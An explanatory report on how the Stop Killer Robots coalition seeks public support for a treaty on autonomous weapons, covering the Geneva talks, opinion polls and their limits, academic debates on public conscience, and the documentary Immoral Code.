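# How Stop Killer Robots builds public support for a treaty on autonomous weapons

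## The campaign, the treaty it wants and why it seeks public support

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a new treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons systems and regulate the others. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. The coalition tries to change that by lobbying diplomats and politicians and by winning over the public.

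### Autonomous weapons systems

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The missile defences on some warships are an example. After the crew switches the system on, its radar detects an incoming missile, software classifies it as a threat, and the gun fires without anyone approving that shot. The crew decides to run the system, but sensor readings and software determine what it fires at, and exactly when and where.

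Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a policy brief for diplomats, defines autonomous weapons by this interval between activation and attack. Under this definition, any weapon becomes autonomous when its users set it to work in this way, so autonomous weapons, unlike landmines, are not a type of hardware.

Drones cause much of the confusion. A drone is a remote-controlled weapon if an operator, however distant, watches a video feed, picks a target and fires. The same aircraft would be an autonomous weapon if the operator launched it to find and strike a certain type of vehicle by itself. Campaigners drew this distinction from the start. Wareham (2013), in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, records Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch telling the London meeting that drone strikes, though objectionable, still had a person choosing the target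 and when to fire. The campaign decided then not to seek a ban on armed drones.

The coalition wants to preserve "meaningful human control", its standard that a person must understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. Under the 2025 brief, operators must understand the system and how it will interact with its surroundings, and must limit its running time, area of operation and types of target. A human's presence alone does not meet the standard. One workshop at the 2013 conference considered a person who presses a fire button whenever a red light comes on, and who is therefore involved but contributes almost nothing. The same workshop found ship defences against missiles useful and acceptable despite their high autonomy, and did not settle where the limit should be.

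### The coalition

Seven NGOs formed the coalition in New York in October 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* lists them as Human Rights Watch, Article 36, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. They launched it publicly in London in April 2013 and called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using "fully autonomous weapons". Several people involved had worked on the campaign against landmines. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with that campaign, told the London conference that she wanted to ban these weapons in the same way.

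According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition until 2021 through Mary Wareham, another veteran of the landmine campaign. Mines Action Canada later handled its money and staffing. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the coalition incorporated as a Swiss association in 2023, but the association was inactive until August 2025, when it began to operate independently in Geneva. Nicole van Rooijen had become executive director in January 2025.

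Membership grew from 48 organisations in 23 countries in the first year to 301 in 76 countries at the end of 2025. A nine-member steering committee, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, sets the strategy. The central organisation is small. From August to December 2025 it took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent about 480,000. Its largest expense was media and communications, at roughly 111,000 francs, slightly more than it spent on staff. Member organisations also run their own national campaigns.

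### The treaty and the main objection to it

The coalition asks for two prohibitions and a set of duties. One prohibition would cover anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used to target people. The other would cover any system its users cannot meaningfully control, whatever it attacks. For all other systems, states would have to ensure that users understand them and limit the area and duration of their use. A ship's missile defence fires at objects, so it could stay in service if the crew met those duties.

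This demand is more nuanced than the ban the campaign called for in 2013. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), its guide for policy makers, already sets out the current combination of prohibitions and rules.

The ban on anti-personnel systems rests on two arguments. The practical one is that civilians may be present wherever such a weapon operates, as may soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. The law protects all of them, but a sensor may not recognise them. The moral argument is that a weapon that matches sensor data to a target profile reduces a person to data, which the coalition calls "digital dehumanisation", and that no machine can understand what it means to end a life. This argument would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. The demand for a ban has made little progress so far. In its August 2026 brief *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, Stop Killer Robots complains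 that states had not addressed anti-personnel systems in the draft text under discussion in Geneva.

Governments that oppose a treaty mainly argue that existing law suffices. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. These rules apply to every weapon, so a commander who releases a machine that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer would break the law today. A treaty, they argue, might also outlaw weapons that an army could use lawfully. Britain took this position at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, when it was the only country to oppose a ban publicly. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, objects that the government says it does not intend to develop fully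 autonomous weapons but resists a treaty against them.

According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), Russia, India and the United States argued at a July 2022 session that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that a machine cannot panic.

Campaigners can answer the legal point fairly well. Humanitarian law governs the use of weapons, whereas a treaty could also cover their development, production and spread. States have also written treaties on particular weapons before, when general rules failed to control them. And it is unclear whom a court could hold responsible for an unlawful attack that no person chose. Campaigners have more trouble with the possibility that machines will one day protect civilians better than soldiers do. Thomas Nash of Article 36, who reported on this discussion in 2013, conceded that the group did not always have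 a "slam-dunk" answer.

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020), a comparison of disarmament campaigns, identifies the same weakness. It argues that it is less clear that autonomous weapons would violate the basic principles of humanitarian law than it was for landmines, and advises the campaign to put human dignity at the centre of its case. The advice is persuasive because arguments about what machines cannot do weaken as the machines improve, while an argument about what people should not delegate does not depend on the state of the technology.

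### How one state can block the rest

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states in 2026. The convention is a framework, and its rules on particular weapons are in attached protocols. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would be what diplomats call a "legally binding instrument", since the states that joined it would be obliged to follow it. Members hold a Review Conference every five years, which is the natural occasion for a decision to negotiate such a protocol.

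Members take decisions by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". When a group of states proposes, for example, to open negotiations on a protocol, delegations discuss the wording and the chair then asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the proposal passes without a vote. If one delegation objects, it fails, even when every other state in the room supports it. The chair can let the matter drop or rewrite the text until the objector withdraws the objection. Rewriting moves the text towards what the most reluctant state will accept.

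At the Review Conference of December 2021, most members wanted a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch, but Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States were among those opposed. The conference ended with a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance. In March 2022 Russia refused to accept the agenda of a five-day meeting, and the dispute took up two of the days. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the Review Conference of November 2026 again produced no mandate to negotiate binding rules.

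Many governments already support a treaty, so a lack of government support is not the campaign's main problem. By the campaign's own count in August 2026, 130 countries supported a legally binding instrument. In December 2025, 164 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution that urged the CCW to complete its draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". Such resolutions do not create a treaty, and in the CCW a majority cannot override an objection.

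### From public support to a treaty

At a UN press conference covered by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, Wareham said a broad movement should "create so much pressure that the governments launch negotiations".

Public support has its most direct effect on individual governments. Rosert and Sauer, summarising research on how campaigns establish new norms, describe two forms of social pressure, mobilising the public and publicly shaming governments that resist. Under either, a government that resists harms its reputation. Evidence of public opinion strengthens this pressure, and the 2021 guide for policy makers cites Ipsos surveys in which more than three in five people opposed autonomous weapons.

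Public feeling can also support a legal argument for a treaty. The Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war, appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty rule applies. Stop Killer Robots (2025) echoed this wording when it told governments at a UN meeting in New York that those dictates were clear and called for a treaty. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause requires, so campaigners can cite it but can't use it to compel a state to act.

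A second purpose of building public support is to stigmatize autonomous weapons. If enough people regard a weapon as shameful, a government that hasn't joined a treaty may still hesitate to use it, and investors may hesitate to finance it. In its annual report, the coalition treats "building stigma" as an area of work separate from diplomacy.

Public backing can also give willing states the confidence to negotiate outside the CCW, and the campaign has precedents for this. After the CCW failed to agree a ban on anti-personnel landmines in 1996, supporters moved to a separate series of conferences, the Ottawa Process, and agreed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. After a similar failure over cluster munitions in 2006, Norway led the Oslo Process, which produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. Both processes took place outside the UN and allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote when consensus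 failed. Human Rights Watch attributes their success to that voting rule, firm deadlines, the inclusion of civil society and a purpose that the participating states shared from the outset.

World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the two earlier campaigns left the CCW after one failed attempt each, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for ten years and two Review Conferences. But Human Rights Watch (2019), speaking for the campaign in Geneva, was already warning that willing states would take another path if the CCW did not negotiate.

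This reasoning does not hold up very well inside the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a news release, names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the most notable blockers. Campaigners can at least try to move opinion in India, Israel and the United States, which hold competitive elections. But in 2022 Russia revoked the registration of the local offices of Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, two of the coalition's leading members. In July of that year Russia and India both tried to stop NGOs from commenting on a draft report in Geneva, and in November 2026 Russia held up the Review Conference in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes. The CCW decides by consensus, so even if the United States changed its mind completely, Russia could still block a treaty there.

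The campaign's reach also depends more on how open a country is than on how important it is to the outcome. In 2025, 41 members of parliament from Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Italy, Nigeria, Paraguay and Sierra Leone signed its pledge in support of a treaty. None of these countries is among the four states that Human Rights Watch names.

Campaigners answer that they do not need the states blocking a treaty. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both the landmine and the cluster munition treaties, and other states made them anyway. The August 2026 brief likewise says that if some states will not join, those that still value international law must go ahead. This is a good account of how a treaty could come about, but it is less convincing on what the treaty would achieve. Landmines were cheap and widespread, so a ban among ordinary states removed a great many of them. The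 most advanced autonomous weapons are likely to belong to the powers that stay outside, which the treaty could restrain only through stigma.

Stigma may be harder to create for autonomous weapons. According to Rosert and Sauer's summary of the research, a campaign's message has to be simple, concrete and emotional, and autonomy in weapons is more abstract and complex than a buried mine. Stigma also does not always last. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty.

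The one precedent for a ban inside the CCW fits the theory of public pressure badly. In 1995 the members prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had brought them into general use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) cites that ban as proof that early action works. But Rosert and Sauer found that campaigning against lasers was less concerted than against landmines, and that the ICRC supplied governments with expertise instead of mobilising the public. The United States and the Soviet Union, two of the powers that could have blocked the ban, had also agreed in 1989 to refrain from dangerous military activities, including the use of such lasers.

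The August 2026 brief describes a third route between staying in the CCW and abandoning it. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of members (65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all countries. By then, 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva draft. Declaring readiness is much easier for a government than backing a conference against the wishes of Washington and Moscow, and public support has a more realistic chance of changing a decision in those 66 countries than in Russia.

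## The opinion polls and what they can show

The campaign's main evidence of public support is three international surveys by Ipsos, a French market research company. In each survey, most respondents opposed using autonomous weapons in war. The results are good evidence that people in most of the countries surveyed dislike these weapons when given a brief description of them. They are weaker evidence of how firmly people hold that view, and none of the surveys included a question about a treaty.

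### The three Ipsos surveys

Ipsos first told respondents that the UN was reviewing lethal autonomous weapons systems, and that these could choose and attack targets without human intervention, whereas with today's drones humans do both. It then asked how respondents felt about the use of such weapons in war.

| Fieldwork | Countries | People | Opposed | In favour | Unsure | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
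| January 2017 | 23 | about 11,500 | 56% | 24% | 19% | Ipsos, apparently |
| November to December 2018 | 26 | 18,795 | 61% | 22% | 17% | The campaign |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 28 | 20,505 | 61% | 21% | 17% | The campaign |

As far as the record shows, the campaign did not pay for the 2017 survey. In *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, Ipsos describes it as part of its own monthly Global @dvisor survey and names no client. Ipsos conducted the 2018 survey on behalf of Human Rights Watch for the campaign, according to its report *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…* (2019).

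Opposition to fully autonomous weapons varied widely between countries in the most recent survey. According to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), it was strongest in Sweden (76%), Turkey (73%) and Hungary (70%). India was the only country with a majority in favour, at 56%. The campaign's own summary, *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*, also reports majorities against the weapons in Russia (58%), the United States (55%) and Israel (53%). Human Rights Watch counts these three countries among the four most notable blockers of a treaty.

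The question covered less than campaigners have sometimes suggested. It was about use in war, but Human Rights Watch announced the 2018 result as opposition to "the development" of these weapons. A person can oppose using a weapon and still want their country to develop it in case an enemy does. The question also did not separate weapons that target people, which the campaign's treaty would prohibit, from those that target objects, many of which it would allow. Some respondents may have been thinking of a ship's missile defence and others of a machine that hunts soldiers, and the results do not distinguish between them.

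The published figures for the last survey differ slightly. Human Rights Watch reported 62% opposed and "nearly 19,000" respondents, while Ipsos reports 61% and 20,505. The 28 national figures on the campaign's page average 61.4%, which supports Ipsos's percentage. Human Rights Watch's number of respondents is close to the previous survey's 18,795 and may have been carried over from it.

### Whether opposition grew

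Mary Wareham, then the campaign's coordinator, said after the 2018 survey that public sentiment was "hardening". Average opposition had risen five points in less than two years, to 61%. Ipsos had added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, but the 2018 average for the 23 countries in both surveys was also 61%, so the additions don't explain the rise. The same 23 countries averaged 61.5% in the last survey, so opposition levelled off after 2018.

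A few countries account for most of that rise. Opposition rose 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, which together contribute about two of the five points. France, Poland and Hungary (13 points each) and South Korea (12) contribute about two more. Some of these gains did not last. French opposition rose from 46% to 59% and then fell to 47%. French views on a weapon few people discuss seem unlikely to have changed that much twice in four years. Differences in who answered the survey are a more plausible explanation.

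Wording may also have affected the results. Human Rights Watch wrote that the 2018 survey "slightly revises" the earlier question, but Ipsos later stated that respondents to all three surveys saw the same text. Human Rights Watch (2021) confirms that the last two surveys used the same question, so the comparison between them is more reliable. However, the upper age limit rose from 64 to 74 in most countries between those two surveys. Older people are more opposed, so this would have raised average opposition slightly in the later survey.

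Changes within single countries need to be interpreted with particular care. Ipsos recruits respondents from online panels of people who have signed up to take surveys. This is not a random sample, so the usual margin of error does not apply, and Ipsos instead gives a "credibility interval", its own estimate of the uncertainty. The interval is plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for 1,000 people and 5 points for 500. In the 2018 report, Ipsos widened these to 5 and 6.5 points to allow for the extra uncertainty from weighting the answers to match each country's population.

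A change between two surveys is more uncertain than either result, because both contribute error. On a rough calculation that combines the wider intervals (the square root of the sum of their squares), the result must change by more than 7 points in a country with 1,000 respondents, and by more than 9 in one with 500, to be distinguishable from survey error. The campaign's page lists rises since 2018 of 5 points in Australia and Sweden and 7 in South Africa, none of which is large enough. The rises in Brazil (16), Israel (12) and Japan (11) are large enough, as is the 12-point fall in France, which the page does not mention.

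The international average is steadier than the national figures because errors in separate samples partly cancel out. But it weights every country equally, so India's 1.4 billion people count as much as Norway's five and a half million. India and China, the two most populous countries in the last survey, were both less opposed than the average, so weighting by population would lower the 61%.

Ipsos also warns that its samples in about ten countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia, are more urban, more educated or better off than the population as a whole. This limits what the surveys can show about three of the four main countries blocking a treaty, and the bias could run in either direction.

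### Reasons and age

In the last survey, Ipsos gave opponents of the weapons a list of concerns and let them choose several. Of these opponents, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% thought the weapons would be unaccountable, 42% worried about technical failures and 24% thought the weapons would be illegal.

These percentages cover only opponents. Opponents made up 61% of respondents and two-thirds of them chose the moral objection, so about 40% of all respondents did. That is a large minority, but choosing a statement from a list takes less conviction than offering the reason unprompted.

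Opposition was lower among people under 35 (54%) than among those aged 50 to 74 (69%). In the 2017 survey, 29% of under-35s were in favour, compared with 18% of people aged 50 to 64. In the United States the figures were 41% and 28%. These surveys can't show whether people turn against the weapons as they get older or whether today's younger generation will keep its views. Either way, the campaign has the most persuading to do among young people.

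### A question about a ban

The campaign commissioned one multi-country poll on policy. In October 2019 the polling company YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their country should work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 73% said yes, 13% said no and 14% were unsure or preferred not to answer. Support ranged from 81% in Ireland to 60% in Finland, where 28% did not know. All age groups were in favour, with support highest among people aged 55 or over.

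Six of these countries were also in the 2018 Ipsos survey, where an average of 67% opposed the use of the weapons. In the YouGov poll, an average of 75% in the same six wanted their government to work for a ban. The companies and questions differed, so the gap means little. But the comparison suggests that Europeans who dislike these weapons are willing to back a ban, at least when the question mentions no downside. The result is less useful for the countries that matter most in Geneva, since YouGov polled none of the four main countries blocking a treaty.

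### Polls as evidence of public conscience

Campaigners also use polls in a legal argument based on the Martens Clause, a provision that appeals to public conscience in cases that no specific treaty rule covers. The clause dates from the 1899 Hague Convention and reappears in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners argue that the Martens Clause applies to them. They reason that if most people think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, using such a machine would offend the public conscience, and they cite polls as evidence that most people do. Human Rights Watch cited the clause in *Losing Humanity*, one of its early reports on the subject.

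Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the claim with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) reports that 55% opposed the weapons and 53% supported the campaign for a ban. Serving soldiers were more opposed than the general public. Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. She later presented the results at an event organised by Article 36, a founding member of the campaign, and argued, according to Good Authority, that anyone who appeals to the public conscience should measure it.

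Carpenter's method addresses an obvious weakness in the legal argument, which is that opinion and conscience are different. A person may support a weapon because it is useful and still think it wrong. Carpenter found that most supporters wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons. The reasons people gave are better evidence of conscience than a bare percentage, although they come from one country.

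Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned how stable such opinions are. For a 2016 article, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, he ran an experiment on a convenience sample of Americans, who were easy to recruit but did not necessarily represent the population. In the group that answered a version of Carpenter's question with no added context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Horowitz asked other groups to imagine that the weapons would protect American troops, or told them that the weapons were or were not more effective than the alternatives.

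Support for autonomous weapons rose significantly when they seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to say that public opposition means the weapons violate the Martens Clause.

Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She objected that Horowitz had primed people with arguments in favour of the weapons without mentioning civilian deaths, malfunctions or a greater risk of war. She saw a similar problem in surveys on torture. Some people will accept torture if the question assumes that it works and that a bomb is about to go off, but this does not show that they have no moral objection to it. She added that 50% of respondents stayed strongly opposed even after the priming, a figure that is hard to reconcile with the 48% in the unprimed group.

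In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz answered that he wanted to know whether opposition would survive the arguments politicians are likely to make, and had not tried to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about these weapons, so their first answer may not be a settled opinion. Some may oppose them only because they dislike weapons in general. He had left out unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already found that people were opposed without them.

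Carpenter has the stronger legal argument, since an experiment on military advantage is little evidence of what people think is right. But Horowitz's result matters more politically, because a campaign for a treaty has to keep its support while governments argue that the weapons save soldiers' lives. In a talk covered by The Colgate Maroon-News, Horowitz said that moral qualms disappeared when people heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the weapons. Any treaty that Russia and the United States refuse to join would face that argument.

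### What changes people's minds

Later experiments tested the campaign's arguments. In *Algorithmic Aversion*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated military operation against insurgents. The commander could send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one, and respondents said which they preferred. Each respondent read one of five randomly assigned versions, which differed in how likely each drone was to hit the wrong target and in whether the text named someone responsible for civilian deaths.

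Most people were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but their preferences shifted quickly towards it when they read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Naming a responsible commander had no clear effect, and the researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign to build its case on human dignity, but the experiment suggests that the public responds more to the risk of error, which may well fall as machines improve. The moral objection that many opponents chose in the Ipsos surveys may therefore be less firm than it looks. However, respondents had to choose between two drones in a lawful operation, in a scenario where the claim about accuracy was true, and campaigners would dispute that claim in a real debate.

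The effect also appears outside the United States. The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, published as *Mind over Metal*. According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, information about the risk of error affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

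### Polls since 2021

The campaign does not appear to have commissioned a global poll since the one it published in February 2021. Ipsos surveyed 20,025 people in 27 countries about autonomous weapons in September and October 2024, but for another organisation, Lex International. The Ipsos release, *New 27-country poll explores opinions…* (2024), describes the method but not the results. More recent evidence comes from academics and from American organisations with their own interests in AI policy.

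The broadest new study is *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), by Andreas Jungherr, Antonia Schlude and Adrian Rauchfleisch. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses, such as analysing satellite images to find supply routes, did not involve lethal force. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting options for attack during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Only the defence system is an autonomous weapon.

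Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and it fell most sharply when a lethal system had no human in control. Such systems received the lowest rating in all nine countries. This supports the campaign's claim that people see something distinctive in letting a machine decide to kill.

But Britain was the only country where the average rating for the autonomous weapon was below the scale's midpoint of 4, and it was only just below, at 3.89. In the other eight countries, people on average found the system slightly appropriate or were close to neutral. The earlier Ipsos surveys, by contrast, found majorities against autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine may have changed opinions, but the wording changed too. Jungherr and his co-authors asked about a "defense system" on a battlefield, which sounds more acceptable than a weapon that selects its own targets, and they acknowledge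 that an offensive weapon would probably have met more resistance.

The study also found that the belief that AI benefits society was by far the strongest predictor of support for military AI. For the six uses together, a person one standard deviation higher on that belief was 0.63 standard deviations more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with the overall score (−0.02). It was associated with lower support for the autonomous weapon on its own (−0.17), though much less strongly than belief in AI's benefits was with higher support (0.74). So the campaign's moral argument seems to influence people's views of the weapons it wants to prohibit without turning them against military AI in general. The study did not cover Russia, India or Israel.

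Two American polls from early 2026 found strong support for human control. The polling company Morning Consult conducted the two polls during and shortly after a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. The first was for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. According to Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79% of 1,976 adults said on 25 February that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The figure was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans.

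Only 21% of respondents wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% preferred to research them without deploying them. Yet 71% agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to understand them and defend itself, even if it chose not to deploy them. A treaty that also prohibited development might therefore win less support in America than a ban on use alone. More than half had heard little or nothing about the dispute with Anthropic, and Morning Consult describes the public as still forming its views.

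Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group on AI policy, paid for the other poll, which surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 73% supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can take a life, and 12% opposed it. Asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 29% of the same people were in favour. The two levels of support add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have given contradictory answers. This was partly because the second question called for a yes or no but offered degrees of agreement.

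Neither American poll included a question about an international treaty. A rule requiring an operator to approve each strike would also fall short of the campaign's standard of meaningful human control.

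## The film "Immoral Code" and the Youth Network

In 2022, Stop Killer Robots released *Immoral Code*, a 23-minute documentary meant to influence what people think of autonomous weapons. The campaign's Youth Network, started in 2020, gives supporters under 30 a way to campaign and to address the UN in their own name.

### Making the film

Stop Killer Robots commissioned the film in late 2019 from Nice and Serious, a creative agency in London. Its editor, Serafima Serafimova, and one of its producers, Rickey Welch, proposed building it around a "social study" in which ordinary people would face moral dilemmas on camera. Matthew Harmer, who had worked with the agency for years, joined as director. He told the film website Directors Notes (2022) that the aim was to show that "you can't code a machine with morals".

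The pandemic delayed filming for about a year, partly because Harmer did not want to record interviews over Zoom. The team then filmed the social study in a London robotics lab and edited it into three parts before interviewing any experts, so the participants' answers influenced Harmer's questions to the experts.

The film premiered before an invited audience at the Prince Charles Cinema in London on 19 May 2022 and went online for free on 24 May. (The campaign's own film page wrongly dates the premiere to 2023.) SGI's *Launch of Immoral Code, a New Documentary by Stop Killer Robots* (2022) lists Amnesty International, Mines Action Canada and Article 36 as partners in the launch. SGI, a Buddhist network in the coalition, was also a partner, and its representative Hayley Ramsay-Jones advised the filmmakers on representation, race and gender. A later list from SGI (2022) adds Human Rights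 Watch and Privacy International.

### What happens on screen

The film begins conventionally, with experts warning of danger. It soon moves to a lab, where participants, some alone and some with a friend or relative, must answer yes or no to questions that appear slowly on a computer screen.

Some of the early questions are whimsical, and Harmer filmed the answers from a moderate distance. As the questions get harder and turn to life and death, the camera moves closer to show people's faces as they struggle. Participants reason aloud, and Human Rights Watch attributes their differing answers to a personal moral code that comes from each person's background, upbringing, values and beliefs.

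Between the rounds of questions, experts discuss the technology and the legal and moral problems it raises. Thompson Chengeta, an international lawyer who leads the campaign's work in Africa, says that machines "can never be able to understand the value of human life". Harmer also filmed the insides of computers and a mock data set of images from which a weapon might learn to recognise people or urban areas as targets. He gave the participants warm, rich colours and the experts darker, slightly faded ones, to contrast human judgement with the machine. The film asks viewers to sign a petition for new international law.

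The social study was a filmmaking device rather than research. The team cast participants for variety, wrote the questions and edited the answers to make a point. The result can show that people find such decisions hard, but not how many would answer in a particular way.

Fat Rat Films' *Working with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots* (2022) describes a separate event in the same month that came closer to counting people's opinions. At Amnesty's London headquarters, 33 members of the public answered 16 yes-or-no dilemmas by stepping silently into one of two lit circles. This made disagreement visible at once, but 33 people are far too few to represent the public.

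### The film's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether it is right to kill someone depends on the circumstances and on the moral judgement of the person who decides.
2. Computer code cannot capture those circumstances or that judgement.
3. Machines should therefore not make decisions to kill.

The dilemmas make a good case that circumstances matter, since viewers can see how much a plain yes or no leaves out. But the differences between participants' answers are a bigger problem for the campaign than the filmmakers suggest. If the answer depends on who is deciding, a soldier's personal morality can also lead to a terrible decision. The laws of war exist partly so that a civilian's survival does not depend on the conscience of the soldier they happen to meet.

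The claim about code is weaker. The film illustrates it by making people answer yes or no, as though a computer could give no other answer. Stop Killer Robots' web page for *Immoral Code* carries the line "Life and death decisions shouldn't equate to 1's and 0's." Computers also store photographs and novels as ones and zeros, and storing information this way does not restrict them to crude decisions. A modern targeting system would learn from many examples, as the mock data set implies. It could weigh many features of a scene and estimate its own uncertainty. Whether it would do this well enough is a practical question that watching people struggle with dilemmas does not answer.

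Like the campaign's case against digital dehumanisation, Chengeta's version of the argument does not depend on how well the machine performs, so it avoids this difficulty. It will probably persuade only people who think that the understanding behind a decision matters as well as the outcome.

### Whether machines would obey the law better than soldiers

Even people who accept that machines lack moral understanding may prefer them to soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot at a movement in a doorway, but a machine does not fear for its life, so its designers could make it hold fire until it had identified a target. In the podcast *Killer Robots and the Future of War*, one speaker hopes that robots, "if done correctly", will make far fewer mistakes than human beings. If they do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

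Stop Killer Robots responds to this objection in *Youth and killer robots*, a web page for young supporters. It points out that people said similar things about landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, which went on to kill and injure hundreds of thousands. It also argues that commanders have to judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, which takes an understanding of context that machines do not have. It adds that with some systems, nobody can find out how the machine reached its decision.

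The comparison with landmines is not very convincing, because a mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, whereas supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to tell people apart. The point about commanders is better, because there is no agreed scale of proportionality that a machine could learn. But a commander could judge proportionality before launch and leave the machine only the task of finding the target, so the point supports limits on autonomous weapons more clearly than a complete ban on those that target people.

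Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, also talks in the same podcast about who answers for a mistake. He imagines women and children being killed by accident and having to tell reporters that the machine did it. He says he would be "crucified" for that answer, and should be.

*Immoral Code* can't settle this dispute, because it compares the machine with participants who, unlike a soldier under fire, are in no danger and have time to think. The drone experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also suggests that viewers persuaded by the film might change their minds if they heard that a machine makes fewer errors.

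### Reviews, audience and effect

Two film websites covered *Immoral Code* in some detail, but neither is fully independent, because Serafimova also works for both. Short of the Week's favourable review, *Immoral Code*, discloses the connection. The critic usually dislikes documentaries about issues because they lecture, but found this film's social study "simply ingenious". An algorithm is abstract and has no character, so a film about one lacks an antagonist. The screen, with its slow, dry questions, partly fills that role. The format also lets viewers answer the questions themselves.

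That is a plausible account of why the film holds people's attention. It also helps explain why a common complaint about campaign films does not really apply to *Immoral Code*, which consists mostly of people thinking and talking. *Slaughterbots*, an earlier short film about killer drones, was meant to frighten. In *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins*, a debate between two experts, Steve Wright's opponent objected that over-dramatic films might cause panic when the subject needs calm discussion.

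The only audience figures come from Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots*, a profile that the campaign seems to have written. It reports more than 150,000 YouTube views, screenings in over 20 countries and subtitles in 11 languages. Views can include repeat viewings and people who didn't finish the film. The online audience is small for a film meant to create worldwide pressure. The screenings may matter more because campaigners can choose who attends, as they did when they showed the film to diplomats in New York in May 2025.

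Nobody appears to have measured whether *Immoral Code* changes viewers' opinions. The profile calls the film "incredibly successful as a campaigning tool", but its figures only show how widely campaigners have used it. The campaign's own polls all predate the film, so they cannot show its effect. A proper test would randomly assign people to watch either *Immoral Code* or an unrelated film, then ask both groups the same questions immediately afterwards and again some weeks later.

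### Who joins the Youth Network and what members do

The Youth Network grew out of the campaign's work with Scouts. In July 2019 campaigners spoke to thousands of them at the World Scout Jamboree in West Virginia, and young people then began writing in to ask how they could help. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Engaging Youth* (2020), the campaign launched the network and a web page for young people and students around International Youth Day, 12 August 2020.

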